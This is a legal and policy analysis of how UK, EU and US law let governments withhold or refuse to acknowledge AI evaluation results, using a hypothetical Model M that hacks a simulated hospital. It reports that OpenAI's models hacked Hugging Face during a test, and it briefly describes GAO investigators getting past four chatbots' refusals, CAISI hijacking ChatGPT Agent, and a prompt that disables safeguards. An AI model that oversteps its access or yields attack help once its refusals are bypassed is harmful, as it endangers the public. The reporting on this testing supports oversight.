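The UK Freedom of Information Act sets out when officials may refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information, whereas American judges developed the rules case by case. The European Union has no general power of this kind, but its law lets whoever wrote a highly classified document keep the document's existence secret.

### Two duties in Britain

Under section 1 of the UK Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority that receives a written request must tell the requester whether it holds the information, a duty known in the Act as "the duty to confirm or deny". It must also supply any requested information it holds. Each duty has its own exceptions, so an official who wants to hide both the contents of the report on Model M and its existence needs a reason for each, much as in the United States.

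Under most exemptions, the official must also weigh the public interest, again separately for each duty. If hospitals have started buying Model M, the public interest in knowing whether the government tested it might outweigh the case for silence about the report's existence, even if the case for hiding the prompt that disables the safeguards is overwhelming. A marking such as Secret is not itself an exemption.

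Five exemptions matter most for AI results.

| Section | What it protects | Must officials weigh the public interest? | When they may refuse to confirm or deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information that came from, or relates to, the security bodies | No | If an answer would reveal any such information |
| 24 | Other information, where national security requires secrecy | Yes | If national security requires it |
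| 27 | International relations, and confidential information from other states | Yes | If an answer would harm relations or reveal such information |
| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | No, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence | If the answer itself would be a breach of confidence |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | If an answer would be likely to harm commercial interests |

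Tribunals have read "required" in section 24 to mean reasonably necessary, so officials don't have to show that an attack is imminent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, could easily justify withholding Model M's dangerous prompt. Withholding the score of 31 in 50 would be harder to justify, especially because AISI regularly publishes such scores.

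DSIT could argue under section 27 that publishing something unwelcome to the United States could damage relations between the two countries. As evidence, it could cite the White House's reported request in September 2026 that American companies withhold new models from AISI. Section 27 also protects confidential information from another state without requiring proof of damage, so it could cover any scores that CAISI had sent to AISI in confidence.

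Like the American exemption for business secrets, section 41 covers only information an authority obtained from someone else, so it could protect the developer's own score for Model M but probably not AISI's.

Section 43 has no such limit. DSIT could withhold AISI's own measurement if publishing it would be likely to reduce the developer's sales, and a bad result might well do so. But customers have the strongest interest in seeing a bad result, so DSIT would find the public-interest test hardest to pass in that case.

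Three other exemptions might suit an AI test better than these. Section 22A covers unfinished research that somebody intends to publish. Section 31 covers information that would help criminals. Section 36 applies if a minister reasonably concludes that disclosure would harm the conduct of public affairs, perhaps because companies would stop letting AISI test their models. All three require DSIT to weigh the public interest.

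### When GCHQ helps with a test

The government set up AISI as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (Buckley, 2024, *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*). A request for AISI's results is therefore a request to DSIT, which is fully subject to the UK Freedom of Information Act. Parliament left GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, out of the Act, along with MI5 and MI6, so GCHQ never has to answer a request, even with a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) reply.

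Section 23 extends much of that protection to information that GCHQ shares with other departments. If GCHQ supplied one of the attack routes in the simulated hospital network, DSIT could withhold every passage about that route without having to show that disclosure would do any harm, and no public interest test would apply. DSIT could also refuse to confirm or deny holding a report if the answer would reveal GCHQ's involvement. The National Cyber Security Centre, which commented on AISI's December results, is part of GCHQ, so its contributions get the same protection.

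This sort of collaboration has become a more natural part of AISI's work. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that AISI's new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Kyle, 2025).

GCHQ's involvement in one part of a test doesn't necessarily make the whole report exempt. In *Corderoy v Information Commissioner* (2017), a journalist and a lawyer sought the government's legal advice on a drone strike in Syria. The Upper Tribunal found that section 23 didn't cover parts of the advice that could be separated from the agencies' work, although other exemptions still protected them. By the same reasoning, DSIT might have to separate AISI's own score from GCHQ's attack route.

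Officials also have to avoid revealing GCHQ's role through their choice of exemption. Section 24 applies only to information that section 23 doesn't cover. If DSIT cited section 24 for its reports on Models M and N but section 23 for a report on another model, readers would know that a security body had contributed to that report. In a 2021 case involving the Foreign Office, the Upper Tribunal allowed departments to cite the two sections in the alternative, without saying which one applies. The requester then learns that the report exists but not whether GCHQ contributed to it.

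### What people have asked the department

No reply to a request for a particular AISI evaluation is publicly known, so it is uncertain how DSIT would answer one. DSIT has answered requests about AISI's other work. In DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024), a requester asked about the guests and budget for an AI safety conference that AISI was organising in San Francisco, and DSIT released part of the information within a week. It disclosed more after a follow-up request, recorded in DSIT's *FOI2024-00441* (2024).

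DSIT has also confirmed that it holds AI records while refusing to release them. When asked for four ministers' official conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems, DSIT (2025) replied that it had them but that the request was too burdensome to process. An NCND reply would have made little sense, because revealing that a minister had used a chatbot would not endanger anyone.

The closest national security example is about the 2024 general election, not AI. DSIT refused two parts of a request under section 24, and the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records that DSIT released more information during the investigation and that the ICO then rejected the complaint about section 24, so a requester can gain information even when a complaint fails.

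Other British authorities do give NCND replies. In June 2017 the journalist Stefania Maurizi asked the Metropolitan Police for information about three people who worked with WikiLeaks. According to the First-tier Tribunal, the police refused to confirm or deny holding any, under a provision that protects personal data, and the commissioner agreed with them. DSIT couldn't use that provision to hide a test of Model M, because information about a model isn't personal data.

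### Certificates and vetoes

A requester can appeal the ICO's decision to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and the balance of public interest. Cabinet ministers and the attorney general can limit that scrutiny.

A minister can sign a certificate stating that information came from or relates to a security body, or that national security requires an exemption. The certificate is conclusive evidence unless a tribunal overturns it. For a national security certificate, the tribunal asks whether the minister had reasonable grounds, not whether it would have made the same decision. Such a certificate establishes only that national security requires secrecy. The public-interest test in section 24 still applies, so the requester could in theory win without challenging the certificate.

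Ministers can also use section 53 to veto a ruling that a department must disclose something, but they need reasonable grounds for that too. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court struck down the attorney general's veto on releasing letters that Prince Charles had written to ministers. Some of the justices held that a minister can't override a tribunal just because he disagrees with it.

### NCND in British courts

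Officials sometimes neither confirm nor deny claims when somebody sues them. The UK Freedom of Information Act doesn't govern those cases, and judges have insisted that the government justify its refusal to answer.

In January 2011, the authorities in Somaliland arrested two British citizens, Mohamed Ahmed Mohamed and a man known as CF. The men said British officials had colluded in their detention, mistreatment and removal to Britain, where the home secretary restricted their movements under terrorism laws. The government neither confirmed nor denied any involvement. A judge rejected their claim and put all his findings on collusion in a secret judgment, so the men didn't know why they had lost.

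In *Mohamed and CF v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014), Lord Justice Maurice Kay ruled in the Court of Appeal that the government had unfairly used "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) to withhold its case from two terrorism suspects. He accepted that courts should sometimes respect NCND, but called it a departure from normal procedure rather than a legal principle. It was not simply a matter of the government "hoisting the NCND flag and the court automatically saluting it". He required the government to give the men at least a summary of its case, even though he accepted that the evidence linking them to terrorism was strong.

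The High Court took a similar approach that year to claims by women who said undercover police officers had deceived them into long relationships. The police asked the court to throw out the claims because they couldn't defend themselves without breaking their NCND policy. Counsel's *DIL and others v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* reports that the judge allowed NCND only for certain individuals and otherwise told the police to admit or deny the allegations. Police Spies Out of Lives, a group that supports the women, says he saw no legitimate public interest in using NCND against their general allegations about police practice.

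An AI case could follow the same division. If a hospital sued the government for approving Model M despite a warning, officials might have good reason not to confirm that GCHQ took part in the test. They would find it much harder to refuse to say whether the government tests AI models at all.

More recently, the UK Supreme Court has made it harder to challenge ministers' claims about harm. In April 1994, gunmen came through a hole in a wall dividing Catholic and Protestant neighbourhoods in Belfast and killed Liam Paul Thompson. His family suspected that the police had known about the danger. Thirty years later, a coroner investigating his death agreed to keep seven folders of documents secret but wanted to publish a short summary, or gist, of the last one. The chief constable accepted a revised gist, but the Northern Ireland secretary objected that it would breach the policy of neither confirming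 nor denying (NCND).

Five UK Supreme Court justices sided with the minister in *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025). They treated "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) as one application of public interest immunity, the rule that keeps evidence out of court if disclosure would do more harm than good. The judge or coroner must accept the minister's assessment of the harm unless it is irrational, lacks evidence or ignores something relevant. The court then decides for itself whether that harm outweighs the interest in open justice.

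The ruling doesn't contradict *Mohamed and CF*, since a judge still makes the final decision. But a judge who has to accept that disclosure would do serious harm will often find little to weigh against that harm. In The Irish Times' *UK court rules against release of Troubles-era information in far-reaching judgment* (2025), Grainne Teggart of Amnesty International UK objected that NCND is "policy, not law". In *Legacy Issues*, Deb, Murray and Tan (2025) blame successive governments' blanket use of NCND for much of the delay in investigating deaths like Thompson's.

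The decision to suppress both gists may be a weaker precedent than the rule about ministers' assessments. A new law had set a deadline of 1 May 2024 for hearing evidence in such inquests, and the coroner had no prospect of meeting it. Publishing a gist would therefore have contributed to an inquest that could not be completed.

Suppose a patient dies after criminals use Model M against a hospital, and a coroner wants to publish AISI's warning. AISI's staff might think a summary would be harmless, but the court would start from the responsible minister's assessment of the harm. The family would have a better chance than Thompson's family did if the inquest could still be finished and the warning were central to how the patient died.

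### Documents held by EU institutions

Regulation 1049/2001 gives every EU citizen and resident a right to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. An institution has 15 working days to answer and can usually extend the deadline once. After a refusal, the requester asks the institution to reconsider and can then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

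Under Article 4, the institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public interest. It must also refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It should still release any part of the document that the exceptions don't cover.

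EU judges defer to EU institutions on security. José María Sison, a Filipino communist leader living in the Netherlands, asked the Council for the documents behind its decision to put him on a terrorism list. In 2007 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, recognised that the Council had "wide discretion". According to a passage of the judgment quoted by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, judges may check only the procedure, the reasons and the facts, and whether there was an obvious error or misuse of power.

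Article 9 adds special rules for "sensitive documents", which protect essential interests, such as public security, and carry one of the three highest EU markings (Top Secret, Secret or Confidential). The lower marking, Restricted, doesn't count. Only officials with clearance may handle a request for a sensitive document, and they must give reasons for a refusal without revealing the secret.

EU institutions keep public registers of their documents, which normally list each document's date and subject. A sensitive document appears there only if its originator consents. In Sison's case, the Court of Justice held that an originator can require even the document's existence to be kept secret. This comes close to a power to neither confirm nor deny. If AISI sent the Commission a Secret report on Model M, Britain could keep it out of the register and ask the Commission not to acknowledge it. If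 the Commission wrote and classified the report, it would be the originator and could make those decisions alone.

The power depends heavily on classification, and the classification rules have long been incomplete. A study published by the European Parliament (2010) criticised the EU's lack of general rules on classifying sensitive documents.

An institution can also say it has no document. The European Ombudsman notes that the Commission applies the regulation only to documents it has registered, so a requester might be told that no report exists even though someone has an unregistered draft. Courts presume such an answer is true, but requesters can challenge it. In May 2025 the General Court ruled against the Commission over text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had said it didn't hold the messages, and the court found that it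 hadn't credibly explained why not.

### What the Commission can do with its own tests

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission compel a company to hand over a model for testing, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out the two permitted purposes. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can check whether a developer is following the law if the developer's documents don't settle the question. It can also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose.

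The European Commission's detailed rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026. They let officials demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's own staff have. Officials can also make the company switch off the logs that would record what they did. The company would then know that the Commission had tested its model but might not know which questions the officials had asked.

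Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the law to keep information confidential. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the duty covers information "obtained in carrying out their tasks and activities" and protects trade secrets and source code in particular. It also protects investigations, national security and classified information.

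That wording is broader than the American exemption for information that an agency obtained from a company. A score the Commission measured itself would arguably count as information obtained in carrying out its tasks. But Article 78 requires officials to respect confidentiality to protect certain interests, and doesn't make every result secret. Once anyone can buy Model M and test it, the bare score of 31 in 50 is hardly a trade secret.

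The Act leaves the Commission with some duties to publish, some choices and some prohibitions:

- It must publish and update a list of the general-purpose models that it treats as posing systemic risk, subject to protection for business secrets.
- It may publish an evaluation result, or a summary of one, that contains nothing confidential. Article 78 also leaves room for official warnings.
- It may not publish business secrets or classified information merely because people would find them interesting.

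The EU must publish a list of models with systemic risk, whereas the US keeps secret which models count as covered frontier models. The two categories differ, though, because the EU presumes systemic risk mainly from the amount of computation used to train a model, which reveals much less than a score on a secret hacking test.

Neither the Act nor the new rules require the Commission to publish an evaluation report. If the Commission is considering a fine, it must show the company the documents it relies on, with other parties' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can usually see more, but they must promise not to share it, and they can't see the Commission's internal documents. The public gets no access through this procedure.

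The Commission can overrule a company's claim that information is confidential if the claim is wrong or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first warn the company, which has a week to object. It can then issue a decision that gives its reasons and sets a release date at least another week away. Since the surrounding provisions are about access for the companies involved, the Commission may use this power mainly to show evidence to an accused developer rather than to inform the public.

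A journalist could still request the evaluation under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission would probably cite the exceptions for investigations and commercial interests. In competition cases, EU courts let the Commission presume that releasing any document from an investigation file would do harm, without examining each one. It could well ask for the same presumption here, because the AI rules restrict access to the file in a similar way. Such a refusal wouldn't be NCND, because it would acknowledge that the file exists.

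### What human-rights law adds

The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 10 but doesn't mention a right to government documents. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights recognised a limited right to them. A Hungarian human-rights group was studying how the police appointed defence lawyers and asked police departments for the lawyers' names and how many times each had been appointed. Two departments refused, and Hungary's courts upheld the refusals because they considered the names personal data.

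The human-rights court ruled for the group. It said that Article 10 gives no general right of access to information, but that a refusal can violate the article if someone needs the information to contribute to public debate. The court considers why the person wants the information, whether the subject is of public interest, whether the person acts as a public watchdog, and whether the information is ready and available.

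A journalist asking for Model M's score would have a strong case on all four points. The score exists, it concerns the safety of hospitals, and informing the public is the journalist's job. But this would establish only that withholding the score interferes with the journalist's rights, and a government can justify such interference on national security grounds. In *Šeks v Croatia* (2022), the court accepted Croatia's refusal to release some classified presidential records to a former politician who was writing a book. In a British case from 2010, it also accepted that telling people whether the state had intercepted their communications would defeat an NCND policy.

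*Kennedy v Charity Commission* (2014) is another obstacle for British requesters, because most of the UK Supreme Court's justices thought Article 10 gave no right to obtain information from the state. *Magyar* came later, but lower British courts generally have to follow the UK Supreme Court until it changes its position.

The Tshwane Principles are the most direct international standard on NCND, but they aren't binding. Civil society groups and academic centres drafted them in 2013, after consulting more than 500 experts, to set out how governments should balance national security and access to information. Under Principle 19, an authority should confirm or deny that it holds the requested information. If a country allows exceptions, they should be for extraordinary circumstances, and the authority should show that merely confirming or denying would endanger a distinct category of information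 that national law singles out for such treatment.

Section 23 of the UK Freedom of Information Act meets only part of that standard. It singles out a category, information about the security bodies, but DSIT wouldn't have to show that confirming GCHQ's part in a test would endanger anything. The NSA's secrecy statute has much the same gap. EU law comes closer, because Article 9 covers only documents with high classifications that protect essential interests.

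### One request, four replies

Suppose Model M has just gone on sale, and a journalist in Dublin asks CAISI, the NSA, DSIT and the Commission for "any report of a test of Model M's hacking ability". Each has such a report. The NSA tested the model in secret, while AISI and CAISI tested it with its developer's agreement. The Commission used its powers under the AI Act. No authority is known to have answered such a request, so the answers given here are predictions based on the law and on how each authority has behaved.

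| Authority | Likely reply | Likely grounds | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | "We have a report", with much or all of it withheld | Business secrets, advice or classification | A federal judge |
| NSA | NCND | Its own secrecy statute | A federal judge, who would usually defer to the NSA |
| DSIT, for AISI | "We have a report", with the dangerous details withheld | National security or commercial interests | The ICO, then a tribunal |
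| European Commission | "We have a file", with most or all of it withheld | Protection of investigations and commercial interests | The Ombudsman or the General Court |

DSIT would probably release the most, partly because AISI already publishes results that name American models. If AISI has published Model M's score, DSIT can point the journalist to it. Otherwise, the journalist can ask the ICO to weigh the public interest, which an American judge wouldn't do for a classified record.

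GCHQ's involvement could change DSIT's answer. If confirming that the test exists would reveal GCHQ's work, DSIT could refuse to confirm or deny it under section 23, and the ICO would not weigh the public interest. The Commission's answer could change similarly if its report relied on a Secret document from a national intelligence service that refused to let anyone acknowledge the document.

The journalist would also have to compare the replies carefully, since the Commission might refuse only because it was still investigating. But if DSIT released its score, CAISI would find it harder to justify withholding its own.

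## Who can check or reveal what the public is not shown?

Congress has the strongest power to see a secret evaluation result, but it can rarely make the government publish one. Judges can see a result too, unless the government claims it as a state secret and keeps it out of the lawsuit. The public is more likely to learn about a model from people outside the government, such as its developer or an independent tester.

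### What Congress can demand

Members of Congress don't need security clearances to receive classified information, although their staff do. Agencies can't use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, though the Justice Department reads that rule as covering committees rather than individual members. If the NSA had a classified report on Model M, a committee could ask for a closed briefing on it.

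Companies give classified briefings as well. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed House committee staff on their newest models and the risks to critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Senators can also question a company in writing. In a letter, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) asked a company which models it had supplied to the Pentagon and at what classification levels.

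People who attend a classified briefing must normally keep it secret, but the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court later held that the clause protected the hearing but not his arrangement with a private publisher. A senator could reveal Model M's score in the same way, though the Senate could punish the senator and agencies might become less willing to brief its committees.

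The Senate intelligence committee can also vote to publish classified information. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The House has a similar procedure, which its intelligence committee used in February 2018 to publish a memo about FBI surveillance. President Trump had approved the release, so the House didn't have to decide whether to overrule him.

A congressional committee can subpoena documents, but the president may claim executive privilege. The Justice Department won't prosecute an official who withholds records on the president's instructions for contempt. The committee can then sue, but these lawsuits are slow. In 2011 a House committee subpoenaed records about a failed operation to track smuggled guns, and the dispute ended only in 2019.

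A developer can't claim executive privilege, so a committee might get Model M's results faster by subpoenaing the company. The government could still try to intervene. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T's records of warrantless wiretaps requested by the FBI, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule for either side and told the department and the subcommittee to negotiate.

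The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, even without a subpoena. CAISI isn't an intelligence agency, so this duty probably doesn't cover its tests. It's less clear whether the duty covers the NSA's tests, because the agency could argue that it examined Model M to protect computer networks rather than to gather intelligence.

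Congress could also require CAISI to publish unclassified results as a condition of future funding. The president would have to sign that condition into law, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### The letters of 2026

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, on 26 June about the reported halt to CAISI's publications. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. But he also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

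In his letter, Budd set no deadline and asked no question that the officials had to answer. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks later, though nothing shows that the letter was the reason. The Associated Press dates Congress's first questions about the halt to August, which overlooks Budd's letter.

Five Democratic senators made more detailed demands on 3 August. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent nine requests to six senior officials and wanted answers within 30 days. They complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the Commerce Department had suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models over an undisclosed security concern. The department and the company then negotiated out of public view for 18 days.

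The senators asked which standards and legal powers the government uses to restrict a model, and how a company can present its own evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, from a capability too dangerous to release. Another question was how the government keeps records, as FOIA and other laws require, when officials informally persuade a developer to make changes, perhaps by mentioning export controls. The senators didn't ask for any test results.

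No reply to Budd or the five senators is publicly known. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the review framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on it. A week later Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to give the testing centre enough money and expertise. They also wanted the Energy Department and qualified outsiders to test models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

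Letters from individual senators have no legal force, and in 2026 the Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they controlled no committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November, which gives them control of the committees from January 2027. The incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, and they could use subpoenas to pursue the five senators' questions.

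### Bills on government testing

Congress was considering several bills on AI testing in late 2026. Any it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 budget. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

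Two Senate bills would give Congress more information about testing. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would create a similar centre and require audits, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The TEST AI Act would set up a pilot project to test AI systems and require a report to Congress within 180 days of the first demonstration, as FedScoop reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*.

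Other proposals would make government testing compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline.

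This bill could make results harder to obtain, because the NSA has its own secrecy statute and could probably neither confirm nor deny having a report on a particular model. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put the Energy Department in charge of compulsory testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that some of those tests would be classified too. Lawmakers who want both compulsory tests and public results would have to require publication in the bill.

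In September, Senate leaders discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

The annual intelligence bills address a narrower problem. The House version would write the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center into law and forbid intelligence agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act* says the Senate version would expand oversight of how the agencies themselves use AI. Under those provisions, a committee could learn how much the NSA spends on testing models without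 learning how any model performed.

### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency and has a legal right to its records. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether officials suppressed a CAISI report for an improper reason, and could publish an unclassified account. But inspectors general can't declassify a result or order an agency to release it. The defence secretary can block some investigations, including at the NSA, on national security grounds, but has to explain the decision to Congress. The Executive Office of the President, which contains the Office of the National Cyber Director, has no inspector general.

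These officials also lack secure jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It can also run its own tests without an agency's cooperation. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and tried to plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

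All four chatbots at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO investigators got past those protections and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO published its conclusions in November but withheld its prompts and methods and didn't name the chatbots in its detailed findings. The GAO, a US government body, published these alarming results about American models five months after the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop.

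### When the evidence is a state secret

Judges also deal with secret evidence outside FOIA cases. Suppose criminals use Model M to shut down a hospital and a patient dies. The family sues the government, arguing that officials knew of the danger, and asks for the NSA's report. The government could claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security.

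The Supreme Court set out the modern rule for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia, killing three civilian observers, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Court held that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, no private need, however great, can outweigh the privilege.

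The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. When the families saw it almost half a century later, it described engine trouble and maintenance failures but revealed little about the secret equipment. The families accused the government of deceiving the Court. An appeals court rejected the accusation in 2005 because the Air Force might reasonably have wanted to protect details of the aircraft itself. The case still shows the risk of accepting a secrecy claim without reading the document.

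The privilege can also cover facts that newspapers have already published. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo detainee sought testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. European courts and journalists had described the prison, but the CIA had never confirmed where it was. The Supreme Court held that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation by the CIA, and it rejected the request.

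That reasoning could extend to a contractor who ran a classified AI test for the NSA. Even if everyone assumed the NSA had tested Model M, a judge might not let the contractor confirm it. The family could still use public evidence and perhaps the developer's own tests. But if the case couldn't go ahead without risking the disclosure of secrets, the judge could dismiss it.

### How a developer could contest a secret result

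A developer would have the strongest reason to challenge a bad evaluation, because it might lose a product. Suppose the agency classifies Model M's result, the Commerce Department then bars foreigners from using the model, and the developer wants to argue that the test was flawed.

To sue the government, a company first needs a decision that it can challenge. If officials ask the company to delay and it agrees, there may be no order for a court to overturn. A lawsuit over OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which followed talks with the administration, would have faced this problem. The company could try to show that officials had coerced it with threats, but it would need evidence of them.

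An export restriction is a real decision, but American law makes it unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers most controls on commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. The company could still argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

The most helpful precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to disclose the classified evidence.

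Model M's developer might therefore learn that the government was worried about hacking, but not that the model broke into a simulated hospital in 31 of 50 attempts. The developer could run its own tests, whereas Ralls could not easily test a president's fears about a wind farm. But it might spend months disproving the wrong concern if it didn't know which test had led to the restriction.

A judge could read the classified report privately, but the company couldn't respond to it. The Supreme Court avoided that problem in 2025 by relying only on the public record when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok. The Senate proposal that Reuters described would let companies contest a blocked release in federal court. If the government had to prove its case there, it would have to either reveal enough of the evaluation to persuade a judge or ask the judge to rely on evidence the company couldn't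 see.

### What the Constitution protects

Americans have no general constitutional right to information the government holds. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a California broadcaster wanted to film inside a county jail after a prisoner's suicide. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment gave journalists no special right of access. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Court unanimously let Virginia limit its records law to state citizens and confirmed that the Constitution doesn't guarantee the information such laws provide.

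The right to see Model M's report therefore comes mainly from FOIA, which Congress could narrow. The public has other rights of access, such as the right to attend criminal trials, but no court has extended them to government tests of technology.

The Constitution gives much stronger protection to someone who already has the report and wants to publish it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government hadn't justified its request. Justice Potter Stewart thought a court could stop publication only if the disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

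A leaked score of 31 in 50 would fall far short of that standard. The prompt that disables the model's safeguards would be a harder case, especially if attackers could use it at once and the developer had no fix. The ruling also left open whether the government could prosecute a newspaper after publication. It gives little protection to the official who leaked the report.

Courts may treat nuclear information differently. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it under the Atomic Energy Act, fearing that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article that November.

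Lawyers still disagree about the *Progressive* case because no appeals court ruled on it. If Model M wrote an accurate weapon design and a journalist wanted to print it, the government would certainly cite the decision. The journalist could answer that one trial judge's ruling in an abandoned case is a weak precedent, though it is probably the strongest one available to the government.

### What developers disclose

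Developers sometimes publish findings that the government keeps to itself. They usually do so in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. CAISI's testers could take control of the agent about half the time by combining the flaws with another attack. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

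The 2026 cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable reveal less about American tests. Transformer noted that they list no flaws found by CAISI. CAISI may have tested Fable too late for Anthropic to include a finding. Either way, the card does not show what the government knew when it suspended the model.

System cards are also selective because the developer writes them. A company can describe a flaw it has fixed and leave out one it hasn't, or say that a government tested the model but omit the score. The company's account doesn't count as an official acknowledgment, so the agency can refuse to confirm it, which leaves readers unable to check whether the company described the test fairly.

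Ten House members from both parties made a similar complaint in September about how companies report accidents. They pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to notice that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their conclusion that the country can't rely on "self-selected public reporting".

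### What developers may not say

A company can agree by contract to stay silent, and the unpublished review framework may require it to do so. Justin Hendrix, who edits the website Tech Policy Press, writes in a statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026) that companies can refuse to answer journalists by citing the framework's confidentiality. Journalists, he writes, have no document to check that claim against.

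Anonymous sources can reveal what a secret rule says, but outsiders can't verify the wording. On 4 August, the day officials discussed the framework with companies, several people briefed on the meetings told reporters how it defined a covered model. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the definition included only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, but didn't clearly define that phrase.

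Clearances impose stricter limits than ordinary contracts. An engineer who receives a clearance signs an agreement to protect classified information for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer surrender his profits from a book because he hadn't submitted it for review, even though the government didn't claim it contained classified information. If the NSA showed its result to one cleared engineer at Model M's developer, she couldn't tell her uncleared colleagues or the public.

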